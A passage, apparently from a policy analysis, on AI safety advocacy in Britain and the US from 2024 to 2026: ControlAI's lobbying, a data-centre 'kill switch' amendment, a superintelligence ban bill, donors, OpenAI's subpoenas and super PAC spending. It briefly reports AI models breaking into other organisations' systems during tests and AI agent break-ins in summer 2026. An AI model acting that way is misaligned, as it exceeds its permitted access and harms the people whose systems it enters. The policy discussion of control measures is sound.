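| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 66 | 1–2 | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 | 3–5 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 42 | 10–20 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

ControlAI gathered names about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but its rate per staff-month falls within Zero Hour's range. Zero Hour's total includes only members of the Westminster Parliament. Counting only those members for ControlAI too puts its rate at the bottom of the range, although this slightly understates its work because the same staff also approached devolved politicians.

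The rate also depends on the starting date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but ControlAI's staff have dated their first briefings to September, and ControlAI gives November on its page about its British work. Counting from September makes the campaign 20 months long and lowers the rate to 2.1, or about 1.6 for Westminster alone.

Another comparison seems to mix two populations. lgonza calculates that ControlAI persuaded 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the 6.8% of councillors who signed a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge. But ControlAI's 125 signatories are 8.9% of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Westminster chambers alone, and 32 of the signatories sit in devolved legislatures. Without those 32, ControlAI's share is about 6.6%.

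Signatures also commit politicians to different things. Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits a member to very little. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment. That is reasonable for a Conservative who had never discussed extinction in public, but less so for a Labour MP, who was repeating a manifesto promise.

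The best argument for ControlAI's performance is that its subject was unfamiliar. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency, whereas lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US representative Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI began. That makes ControlAI's 125 names more impressive than they look from the rates alone. But the unfamiliar subject may also have made the campaign easier, because no organised opponent was lobbying the same backbenchers. The evidence supports the claim that the campaign was fast and cheap, but not that it was more efficient than every comparable one.

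Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the Big Ask began, even though the campaign looks the least efficient in the table. Signatures per staff-month measure how well a group recruits politicians, but they are a poor guide to whether those politicians can change the law.

### Who met ministers

British ministers decide which bills get most of Parliament's time. lgonza and the co-author counted published ministerial meetings about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 with the AI industry and its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry organisations combined had 28.

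The totals for ControlAI and industry do not measure the same kind of lobbying, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers while companies concentrated on ministers. The industry figure is a minimum, since nobody publishes records of MPs' own meetings, meetings with special advisers or informal contacts. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet companies. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, which a count of ministers' meetings may not include.

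ControlAI had wealthy backers, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but it still had little access to the people who control the parliamentary timetable, which is the resource that matters most at Westminster. A group in this position should find it much easier to start a debate than to pass a law.

### Superintelligence reaches the parliamentary record

In December 2025 ControlAI publicised the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, they included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

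In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Peers asked ministers about superintelligence again on 26 January and 3 February. On 3 February Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. He said the government was using its testing body, the AI Security Institute, to assess the risk.

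A Lords debate is not binding, but these dates bear on whether advocates can help open a policy window. Parliament's attention rose months before the AI agent incidents of July 2026, and after ControlAI had spent over a year briefing the people who spoke, as one would expect if a problem broker was having an effect. But AI was also improving and in the news everywhere, so some of this attention would have come anyway. lgonza reports a similar sequence in Canada, where one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months and several hearings on superintelligence followed. The Canadian example strengthens the case, although the report comes from the same sympathetic writers.

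### The "kill switch" amendment

On 18 March 2026 Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting essential computer systems. Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. Amending a government bill was a sensible tactic for a group without ministerial support, because the government had already given the bill time in Parliament.

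New Clause 12 (NC12) would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. An emergency meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment, hold regular exercises and fix the cause of an incident before restarting. Ministers would have given them as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged an order in the High Court.

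The amendment also defined superintelligence as AI that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that this could have been the first legal definition anywhere. The wording presented superintelligence as a national security issue, which is easier for a Conservative or a defence specialist to support than a warning about extinction. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru backed the clause, ranging from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Desmond Swayne.

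The government did not endorse it, and the bill left the Commons in June without it. Backbenchers could do little alone, as another vote at that stage showed. MPs rejected a clause requiring a strategy on foreign technology by 255 to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed a similar power in the Lords. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing models elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

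This was a good reason not to expect a British switch to end the danger, but Sobel and Clement-Jones had not promised that it would. Miotti argued more narrowly that ministers would need the power if someone used British data centres for a cyberattack or tried to build superintelligence in Britain. The more serious difficulty is that a system running in several countries could continue after one of them shut down its data centres. According to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is himself alarmed about AI, thought a single country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure.

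The government chose a smaller change to the same bill. On 12 October it said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks and look at ways to report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed an amendment meant to help officials learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. According to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026), the bill was due for a major vote on 24 November. The government still did not support the kill switch, which had little chance of surviving in the final law without that support.

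### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI drafted a bill to ban superintelligence before it had a parliamentarian to introduce it. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped with the text. The group's website invited any interested parliamentarian to table the bill.

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* summarises the main provisions:

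- Nobody could develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system in the UK.
- The state would monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to building one.
- Offenders could face large fines or prison.
- The government would have to seek an international agreement with the aim of a global ban.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system capable of seriously damaging national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition would cover a dangerous model even if it fell below a computing threshold. But nobody can test a system for this ability before building it, and a test afterwards might come too late. In practice, regulators would rely mostly on the bill's rules on precursors. They would have to decide which experiments and computing facilities brought a company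 too close to superintelligence, and a broad list could restrict a good deal of ordinary AI research.

Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, which this one lacked. On the day Sobel spoke, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not back the ban but were exploring narrower action on national security.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two chambers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories. The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than ControlAI's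 125 signatures, because the earlier statement called only for binding regulation.

The bill's second reading, when the Commons first debates a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually wait behind others on the Fridays set aside for private members, and many never get a debate. Sobel's bill appears to have been one of these. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate on regulating advanced AI, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is correct, MPs did not debate the ban on 13 November.

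Without ControlAI, an MP would probably still have proposed strong AI legislation after the summer's incidents. It is much less likely that a complete bill would have been ready within weeks, or that dozens of parliamentarians would already have known enough to support it. The group clearly affected what Parliament discussed, but it did not come close to securing the majority that a law would need.

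### The prime minister's position by the end of November

Burnham had told MPs in September that AI posed risks to national security but might also help to reduce them. On 30 November he went much further before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees. He said the world was at a "tipping point" because AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20.

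10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the safeguards Burnham wanted other countries to accept. Humans should keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene when something goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how companies manage those risks. Governments should keep the technology away from people who would misuse it. Burnham did not propose a ban on superintelligence or a British law requiring these safeguards.

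Burnham's plan to use the G20 matches a request in the September letter. The timing means the letter could have influenced him, but Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had also called for a treaty that month, and a prime minister about to chair the G20 would naturally seek an agreement there. Burnham himself cited other sources. He read MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also said a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had involved AI tools, and praised Narayan for improving the government's understanding.

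The institute's officials could reach Burnham directly and spoke with the government's authority. Knaggård found the same advantage among climate brokers who worked inside government. ControlAI may have made such warnings easier to accept, but there is stronger evidence that the officials changed the prime minister's mind.

### Protest and the case for a broader base

Other campaigners have tried to influence politicians through street protests. PauseAI, an activist group with local chapters, wants companies to stop developing more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, the founder of its US branch, spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a crowd of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, with signs that few outsiders would have understood.

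A crowd of that size is unlikely to make a politician worry about losing votes. Protest movements can also be harmed by the actions of people they cannot control. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but opponents of a pause could still use the connection against it.

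Transformer argued that the whole AI safety movement was too insular. For years its members had preferred technical papers and private meetings to public campaigning, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Meanwhile, far more people had come to worry about job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance. Transformer thought these concerns could lead the public to think about extinction if safety advocates gave up some control over the message.

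Many advocates fear that legislators would then address jobs and privacy but not extinction. This fear seems reasonable, since a broad coalition won the campaign against the federal ban on state AI laws while hardly mentioning catastrophic risk.

The British campaigns in lgonza's comparison support building a broad base more than lgonza suggests. lgonza cites Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote, whose volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges but sent only 10,315 emails to candidates, as evidence that public support is hard to turn into action by politicians. ControlAI avoided that difficulty by briefing politicians directly. Yet the two campaigns with the clearest effect on national policy, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, both had large public followings. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and more than 100 organisations joined its coalition.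 Briefings may be the most efficient way to get a politician's signature, but voters give that politician a reason to take political risks for a bill.

ControlAI has started to combine the methods. It has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and has set up local chapters. The emails have won few signatures, but they might matter more in a vote on a bill, when MPs would want to know whether their constituents were watching.

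### A ban or smaller steps

Supporters of a ban think regulation cannot make superintelligence safe, because nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers. Sobel told the Commons that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". On this view, audits and incident reports suit products whose faults people can repair, but the first serious failure of a superintelligent system might be irreversible, so the only safe time to intervene would be before anyone built it. Sobel does not see a ban as hostile to AI in general, since companies could still develop specialised tools for medicine, science and public services. He sees a British law as the first step towards a treaty binding other countries too.

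ControlAI has worked with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. Two weeks after Sobel's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in the US Congress.

Those who prefer smaller measures want different things. Darren Jones wanted a treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". In a letter quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he said he was seeking a safety-first approach, not a ban on innovation. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister who supports ControlAI's campaign, called for binding global rules that would require developers to test very powerful models and fit them with off switches. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes has argued for a law covering AI across all sectors and a single AI regulator to replace the many bodies that now supervise it.

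Another peer, Lionel Tarassenko, proposed using the cyber bill to give the AI Security Institute legal powers, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. The institute already tests many leading models, but it relies largely on companies' consent. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A legal right to test models would address this immediately, without Parliament first having to agree on what superintelligence is or whether anyone can control it.

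The government objected to both the kill switch and the ban on the grounds that companies could continue their work abroad. Supporters of the ban accept this, which is why their bill would require ministers to seek a treaty. They believe Britain would be more persuasive if it had already accepted the restriction. Their critics fear that Britain would lose research and investment, and with them some of its influence over the countries where most leading models are built. Both predictions are plausible, and no country has tested them by passing such a law.

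The choice also depends on how soon superintelligence is likely to arrive. If it is decades away, officials would have time to use testing powers and incident reports to learn what stronger rules should contain. If companies could build it within a few years and could not control it, a law that started small and took five years to strengthen would come too late. Many supporters of a ban hold the second view, so they may see a compromise that a minister finds reasonable as a failure to address the danger.

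Positions in Parliament have been less opposed than this suggests. Clement-Jones and Camrose supported ControlAI's campaign while proposing measures well short of a ban, and Sobel worked on the kill switch before he introduced his bill. A demand for prohibition may make a testing requirement look moderate. The government offered its own amendment on AI incidents six weeks after Sobel introduced the ban, but the break-ins by AI agents that summer are enough to explain the amendment without any pressure from the bill. The tactic is also risky for those who want a ban, because passing a modest law could end the chance of passing a stronger one.

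## August 2025 to November 2026: donors, super PACs and subpoenas

ControlAI ran its parliamentary campaign with about three people, but its backers included a co-founder of Skype. Many AI safety groups have a small staff and rich supporters, and in August 2025 their opponents began to pay attention to the supporters. Technology investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). It said it faced a "vast force" trying to slow AI down, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That month, OpenAI also began serving subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on small non-profits that had criticised it, asking who funded them.

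### Staff, budgets and lobbying

Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, had three full-time employees in October 2025, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Its founder, Sneha Revanur, was not one of them because she was still in college. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had one employee, Tyler Johnston. He said it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). ControlAI had at most fifteen employees, and PauseAI relies heavily on volunteers.

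Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in Washington, was larger. Its 2024 tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, lists eight employees, revenue of $5.2 million and spending of $2.6 million. Although its staff was small, ARI could afford people who already knew Congress. About half its spending went on pay and benefits, including $463,000 for one senior vice president of government affairs, and it paid two outside lobbying firms a total of $467,500.

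ARI was less financially secure than its revenue suggests. That year's income included $3.1 million that donors had promised but not yet paid. At the end of December, the group had about $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for five weeks at its average rate of spending.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, is well funded, though its Brussels office was tiny. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth roughly $665 million.

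Federal lobbying reports allow a rough comparison with the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) disclosed $230,000 in expenses in a report posted that October. OpenAI disclosed about $1.8 million for all of 2024, and Meta about $24 million. If ARI's report covered the usual three months, ARI was spending on lobbying at roughly half OpenAI's average rate and 4% of Meta's.

The comparison with Meta exaggerates the gap on AI bills, because Meta also lobbied on privacy, children's safety and tax. But the totals leave out state lobbying, advertising and most of trade associations' work for their members. They also leave out access to officials, such as the industry's far more frequent meetings with British ministers.

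### The charge about wealthy donors

Critics say that a few rich people fund groups that look small and separate. Some of the evidence dates from 2023, when Matsakis traced the money behind several new think tanks. Much of that money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By then, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

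Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety and gave $2.7 million in one year to Rethink Priorities, which funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A congressional office that heard from both the Center and the Institute might have thought the two were independent, though much of their money came from one couple.

People also move between the groups. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*. Both groups were among the three sponsors of SB 1047. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, had been a programme officer at Open Philanthropy.

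A second version of the charge concerns Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supports ControlAI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Some funders of AI safety advocacy could therefore profit if Anthropic outperformed its competitors. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors".

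The groups answer that their staff believe what they say. Calvin told the *San Francisco Standard* that OpenAI seemed unable to accept that Encode consisted of people who "actually care about this". ARI started with its co-founder's own money. Its funding sources may have changed as its income grew, but nobody can check this from its tax return because groups of its legal type do not have to publish their donors' names.

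The evidence that many groups share funders is stronger than the evidence that the funders direct them. Much of the $330 million paid for research unconnected to any bill. The groups' demands also do not reliably match Anthropic's interests. Encode sponsored SB 1047 months before Anthropic's objections weakened it. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. A ban would limit how far Anthropic and its competitors could develop their models, so an investor looking only for profit would have little reason to support it.

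Donors can still influence a field without telling anyone what to say, because they decide which organisations survive.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a Washington non-profit that lobbied Congress for strict rules. In 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers of the most powerful systems to get government permits. By the spring of 2025 it had almost run out of money. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for donations and argued that the field's main funders spent too much on research and too little on advocacy. The centre closed that year.

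Green-Lowe was trying to save his organisation, so his account of the funders is not neutral. The funders may have thought the centre's bill had no chance, or that other groups lobbied better. But the centre had no members and sold nothing, so it had little other income once a few grant-makers decided against funding it. A company that loses a vote in Congress, by contrast, can keep paying its lobbyists from sales.

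The closure came only months before other AI safety supporters began raising tens of millions of dollars for elections. A group can run out of money even as its movement raises more, because better-funded groups have no obligation to support it. Groups that know this may avoid positions their main donor dislikes, though outsiders could seldom tell.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Encode had filed an amicus brief (a legal argument from someone outside the case) supporting some of Musk's points. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena at home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode also received one. On 19 August a man arrived at Johnston's home in Oklahoma with subpoenas for him and the Midas Project. By 20 October at least seven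 non-profits had disclosed subpoenas, including FLI and the San Francisco Foundation.

OpenAI asked the Midas Project for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. Calvin's subpoena also covered SB 53, which was still before the California Legislature. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said the company wanted his communications about the bill with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another non-profit, reportedly had to answer a similar request about SB 1047.

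Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He said that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation, and that the other non-profits had also opposed the restructuring and might have had Musk's support. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other standards.

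It was reasonable to ask whether Musk had paid for a brief that helped him. The suspicion had some basis for FLI, to which he had given $10 million in 2015, but for other groups the evidence was very thin. OpenAI suspected one coalition partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly owners said they had named it after the street's former name.

Kwon also said the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money. Musk filed his first suit roughly 19 months earlier, so Kwon may have been right about the date. But the timing is weak evidence about funding, and a secret billionaire backer is unlikely given that the group's income was below $75,000.

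The requests about state bills are harder to defend, because a group's work on SB 53 had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that he struggled to see how even the question of Musk's funding was relevant. The judge had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's past plans for the company, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain.

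#### What the subpoenas cost

Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. It refused to hand over any documents, saying Musk did not fund it, and by 10 October it had heard nothing further. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted, but insurers then declined to cover the Midas Project, at least one because of the Musk dispute. A legal bill of $20,000, trivial for OpenAI, would have taken more than a quarter of the Midas Project's annual income.

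Besides creating legal costs, the subpoenas put confidential sources at risk. The Midas Project had written a critical report on OpenAI using confidential conversations with former employees. Handing over records of those conversations would have exposed its sources, and future sources might have kept quiet even if a court eventually blocked the disclosure.

The subpoenas do not seem to have changed SB 53, which passed in September. Calvin waited to speak publicly until Newsom had signed it, because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. The publicity that followed hurt OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power". Still, three people who have to answer a subpoena have less time to work on a bill, and nobody can measure what they would otherwise have done.

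### Two election networks

Leading the Future copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. His defeat could serve as a warning to other politicians against opposing crypto. Leading the Future wanted a single, light federal framework for AI instead of separate state laws, and was willing to support candidates of either party.

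The network's best-known donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the network had over $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026 and, by its own count, had raised more than $125 million in 2025. HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) notes that the main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. One affiliate supported Democrats, another supported Republicans, and a non-profit arm could run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

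AI safety supporters formed a rival network, Public First. Its co-founder Brad Carson was also president of ARI, whose 2024 tax return lists him as unpaid and working ten hours a week. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, the network's fundraising organisation, had raised $80 million by the summer of 2026, half of it from Anthropic.

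Anthropic's $40 million is about fifteen times what ARI spent on everything in 2024. It also makes the charge about donors stronger than it was in 2023, because a leading AI company was now openly the largest funder of an election campaign for AI regulation. Anthropic may well believe in the rules it supports, but it had also already adopted many of the practices that state laws require, so those laws cost it less than they would cost a company that had adopted none.

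### Alex Bores loses in Manhattan

Early on, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district in Manhattan. He wanted independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch. He also proposed taxing AI to pay people whose jobs it displaced. Advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and the support he received from rival super PACs.

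On 23 June 2026, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, in a crowded field (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). With most votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, AI committees spent more than $27 million on the race. Leading the Future accounted for just over $8 million of that, and most of the rest supported Bores. Public First alone spent $15 million.

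Among the AI groups, the side that spent more lost, although the result looks like a victory for industry money. Lasher also had the endorsement of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of Governor Kathy Hochul, for whom he had been director of policy. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million supporting him. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future spent about $18 million, against about $19 million on the other side, not counting what the candidates raised themselves. Because outside spending was nearly equal, Lasher's endorsements and local connections are a simpler explanation than industry money for the four-point gap.

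Transformer adds that some observers thought the attacks had made Bores better known. He might have lost by more if the industry had ignored him. Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either of the big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race.

The victory weakened Leading the Future's donor support. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. The race also mobilised AI safety supporters, as earlier research on lobbying would have predicted.

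### The November results

Both networks claimed success after the midterm elections on 3 November 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wanted | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Notable winners | Jared Moskowitz, Ben McAdams | Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Valerie Foushee |
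| Notable defeats | Darline Graham | Alex Bores, in the primary |

Wiener won a seat in the House. Public First had passed $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Rutinel had worked on AI regulation in Colorado's legislature. A third committee, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates it considered too close to the industry, and both lost.

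Graham was a Republican senator running in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her campaign. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that she lost in a strong year for Democrats, and that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where nearly all their statewide candidates lost. Sherrod Brown, whom the crypto industry had targeted in 2024, won a Senate seat in Ohio.

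### What a few races can show about money

The two networks' success rates mostly reflect which candidates they picked. Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. A committee that gave one dollar to each of 48 candidates with a nine-in-ten chance of winning could expect about 43 of them to win, even though the dollar made no difference. Public First's lower rate doesn't show that its spending was less effective, because it may have chosen closer races.

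A count of election wins also depends on when it is made. In the spring, Leading the Future claimed a victory in North Carolina, where its advertising had helped Laurie Buckhout win a crowded Republican primary, but she lost to a Democrat in November.

Outside money has the best chance of making a difference in primaries, since voters often know little about the candidates and can't simply vote for their party. Both networks seem to have thought so. An analysis of federal records by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS, found that the two had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The most plausible case of money deciding a race is Foushee's narrow primary victory in North Carolina, where a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million, but nobody knows how she would have done without it.

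Helping to elect a candidate also does not guarantee their vote. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. McAdams, a Democrat from Utah and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Candidates may not have asked for a committee's help, and they have no legal obligation to it.

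The largest effect of this spending may be on politicians it never targeted. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide to leave AI alone, and that decision would not show up in any election result. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thought voters had become the greater threat. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, although HR NEWS points out that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote.

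### How poor the groups are

Whether the groups are poor depends on whether one counts a single organisation, the network it belongs to, or the donors behind the network.

| What is counted | AI safety side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Encode: three full-time staff; ARI: $2.6 million spent in 2024 | Meta: about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 |
| An election network | Public First: over $63 million in 2026 | Leading the Future: at least $54 million in 2026 |
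| Donors | Open Philanthropy: over $330 million on AI risk by 2023; Buterin: about $665 million to FLI | Andreessen and Horowitz: $116 million in political donations for 2026, besides the companies' own revenue |

Encode and the Midas Project clearly had few resources. ARI had less money than the largest companies but was not poor for a Washington non-profit. In the 2026 elections, the AI safety side as a whole spent at least as much as the network formed to oppose it. The safety side's donors are rich, though the companies they want to regulate have far more money.

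A group's money and staff matter to a particular bill only if they could have been used on it. Public First had not started spending when SB 1047 passed, the federal ban was defeated in July 2025 and SB 53 was signed, so its spending cannot explain those outcomes. Philanthropic grants can partly explain all three, because they paid for staff who drafted and lobbied. But a grant to a university laboratory was of no use to Encode in Sacramento, and US law limits how much of its budget a charity can spend on lobbying. The groups won those earlier fights with small staffs and with allies that included unions, governors or a friendly company. By the end of 2026, at least part of the movement was no longer poor.

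### The expected flood of money

The movement may soon have much more money. Employees of the leading AI companies, many of whom worry about AI safety, own shares that they will be able to sell once the companies list on the stock market. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

*The Flood*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, compares this money to the Nile's annual flood, which watered Egypt's crops if farmers had dug enough channels and otherwise drowned them. He thinks well-spent donations could help presidential candidates talk about AI safety in 2028 and make it easier for a divided Congress to act, but that money sent through a few highly visible channels will provoke opponents and raise suspicion. He says heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject.

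Leicht mainly worries that Washington has only a few AI safety advocacy groups and that most of them share one strategy. His example is a draft federal bill in which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte offered national safety rules in exchange for overriding many state laws. ARI opposed it and ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. According to Leicht, ARI said little in the campaign about what the bill would do for safety. He fears that legislators who care about AI risk will learn not to propose compromises.

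He admits that he liked the bill and that it was unlikely to pass. He also finds ARI's strategy reasonable on its own. The group expected better terms later, and its coalition partners, unions and child-safety campaigners, would not have accepted the trade. He objects that donors who disagree with this strategy have almost nowhere else to give. He wants them to build new organisations before the money arrives, including some that can talk to Republicans and some that would accept a deal.

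The closure of the Center for AI Policy supports his case, because a wider range of donors might have kept it open. But his remedy could also lead to a dozen well-funded groups giving Congress a dozen incompatible bills and missing a policy window while they argued. Opponents could then quote whichever group asked for the least.

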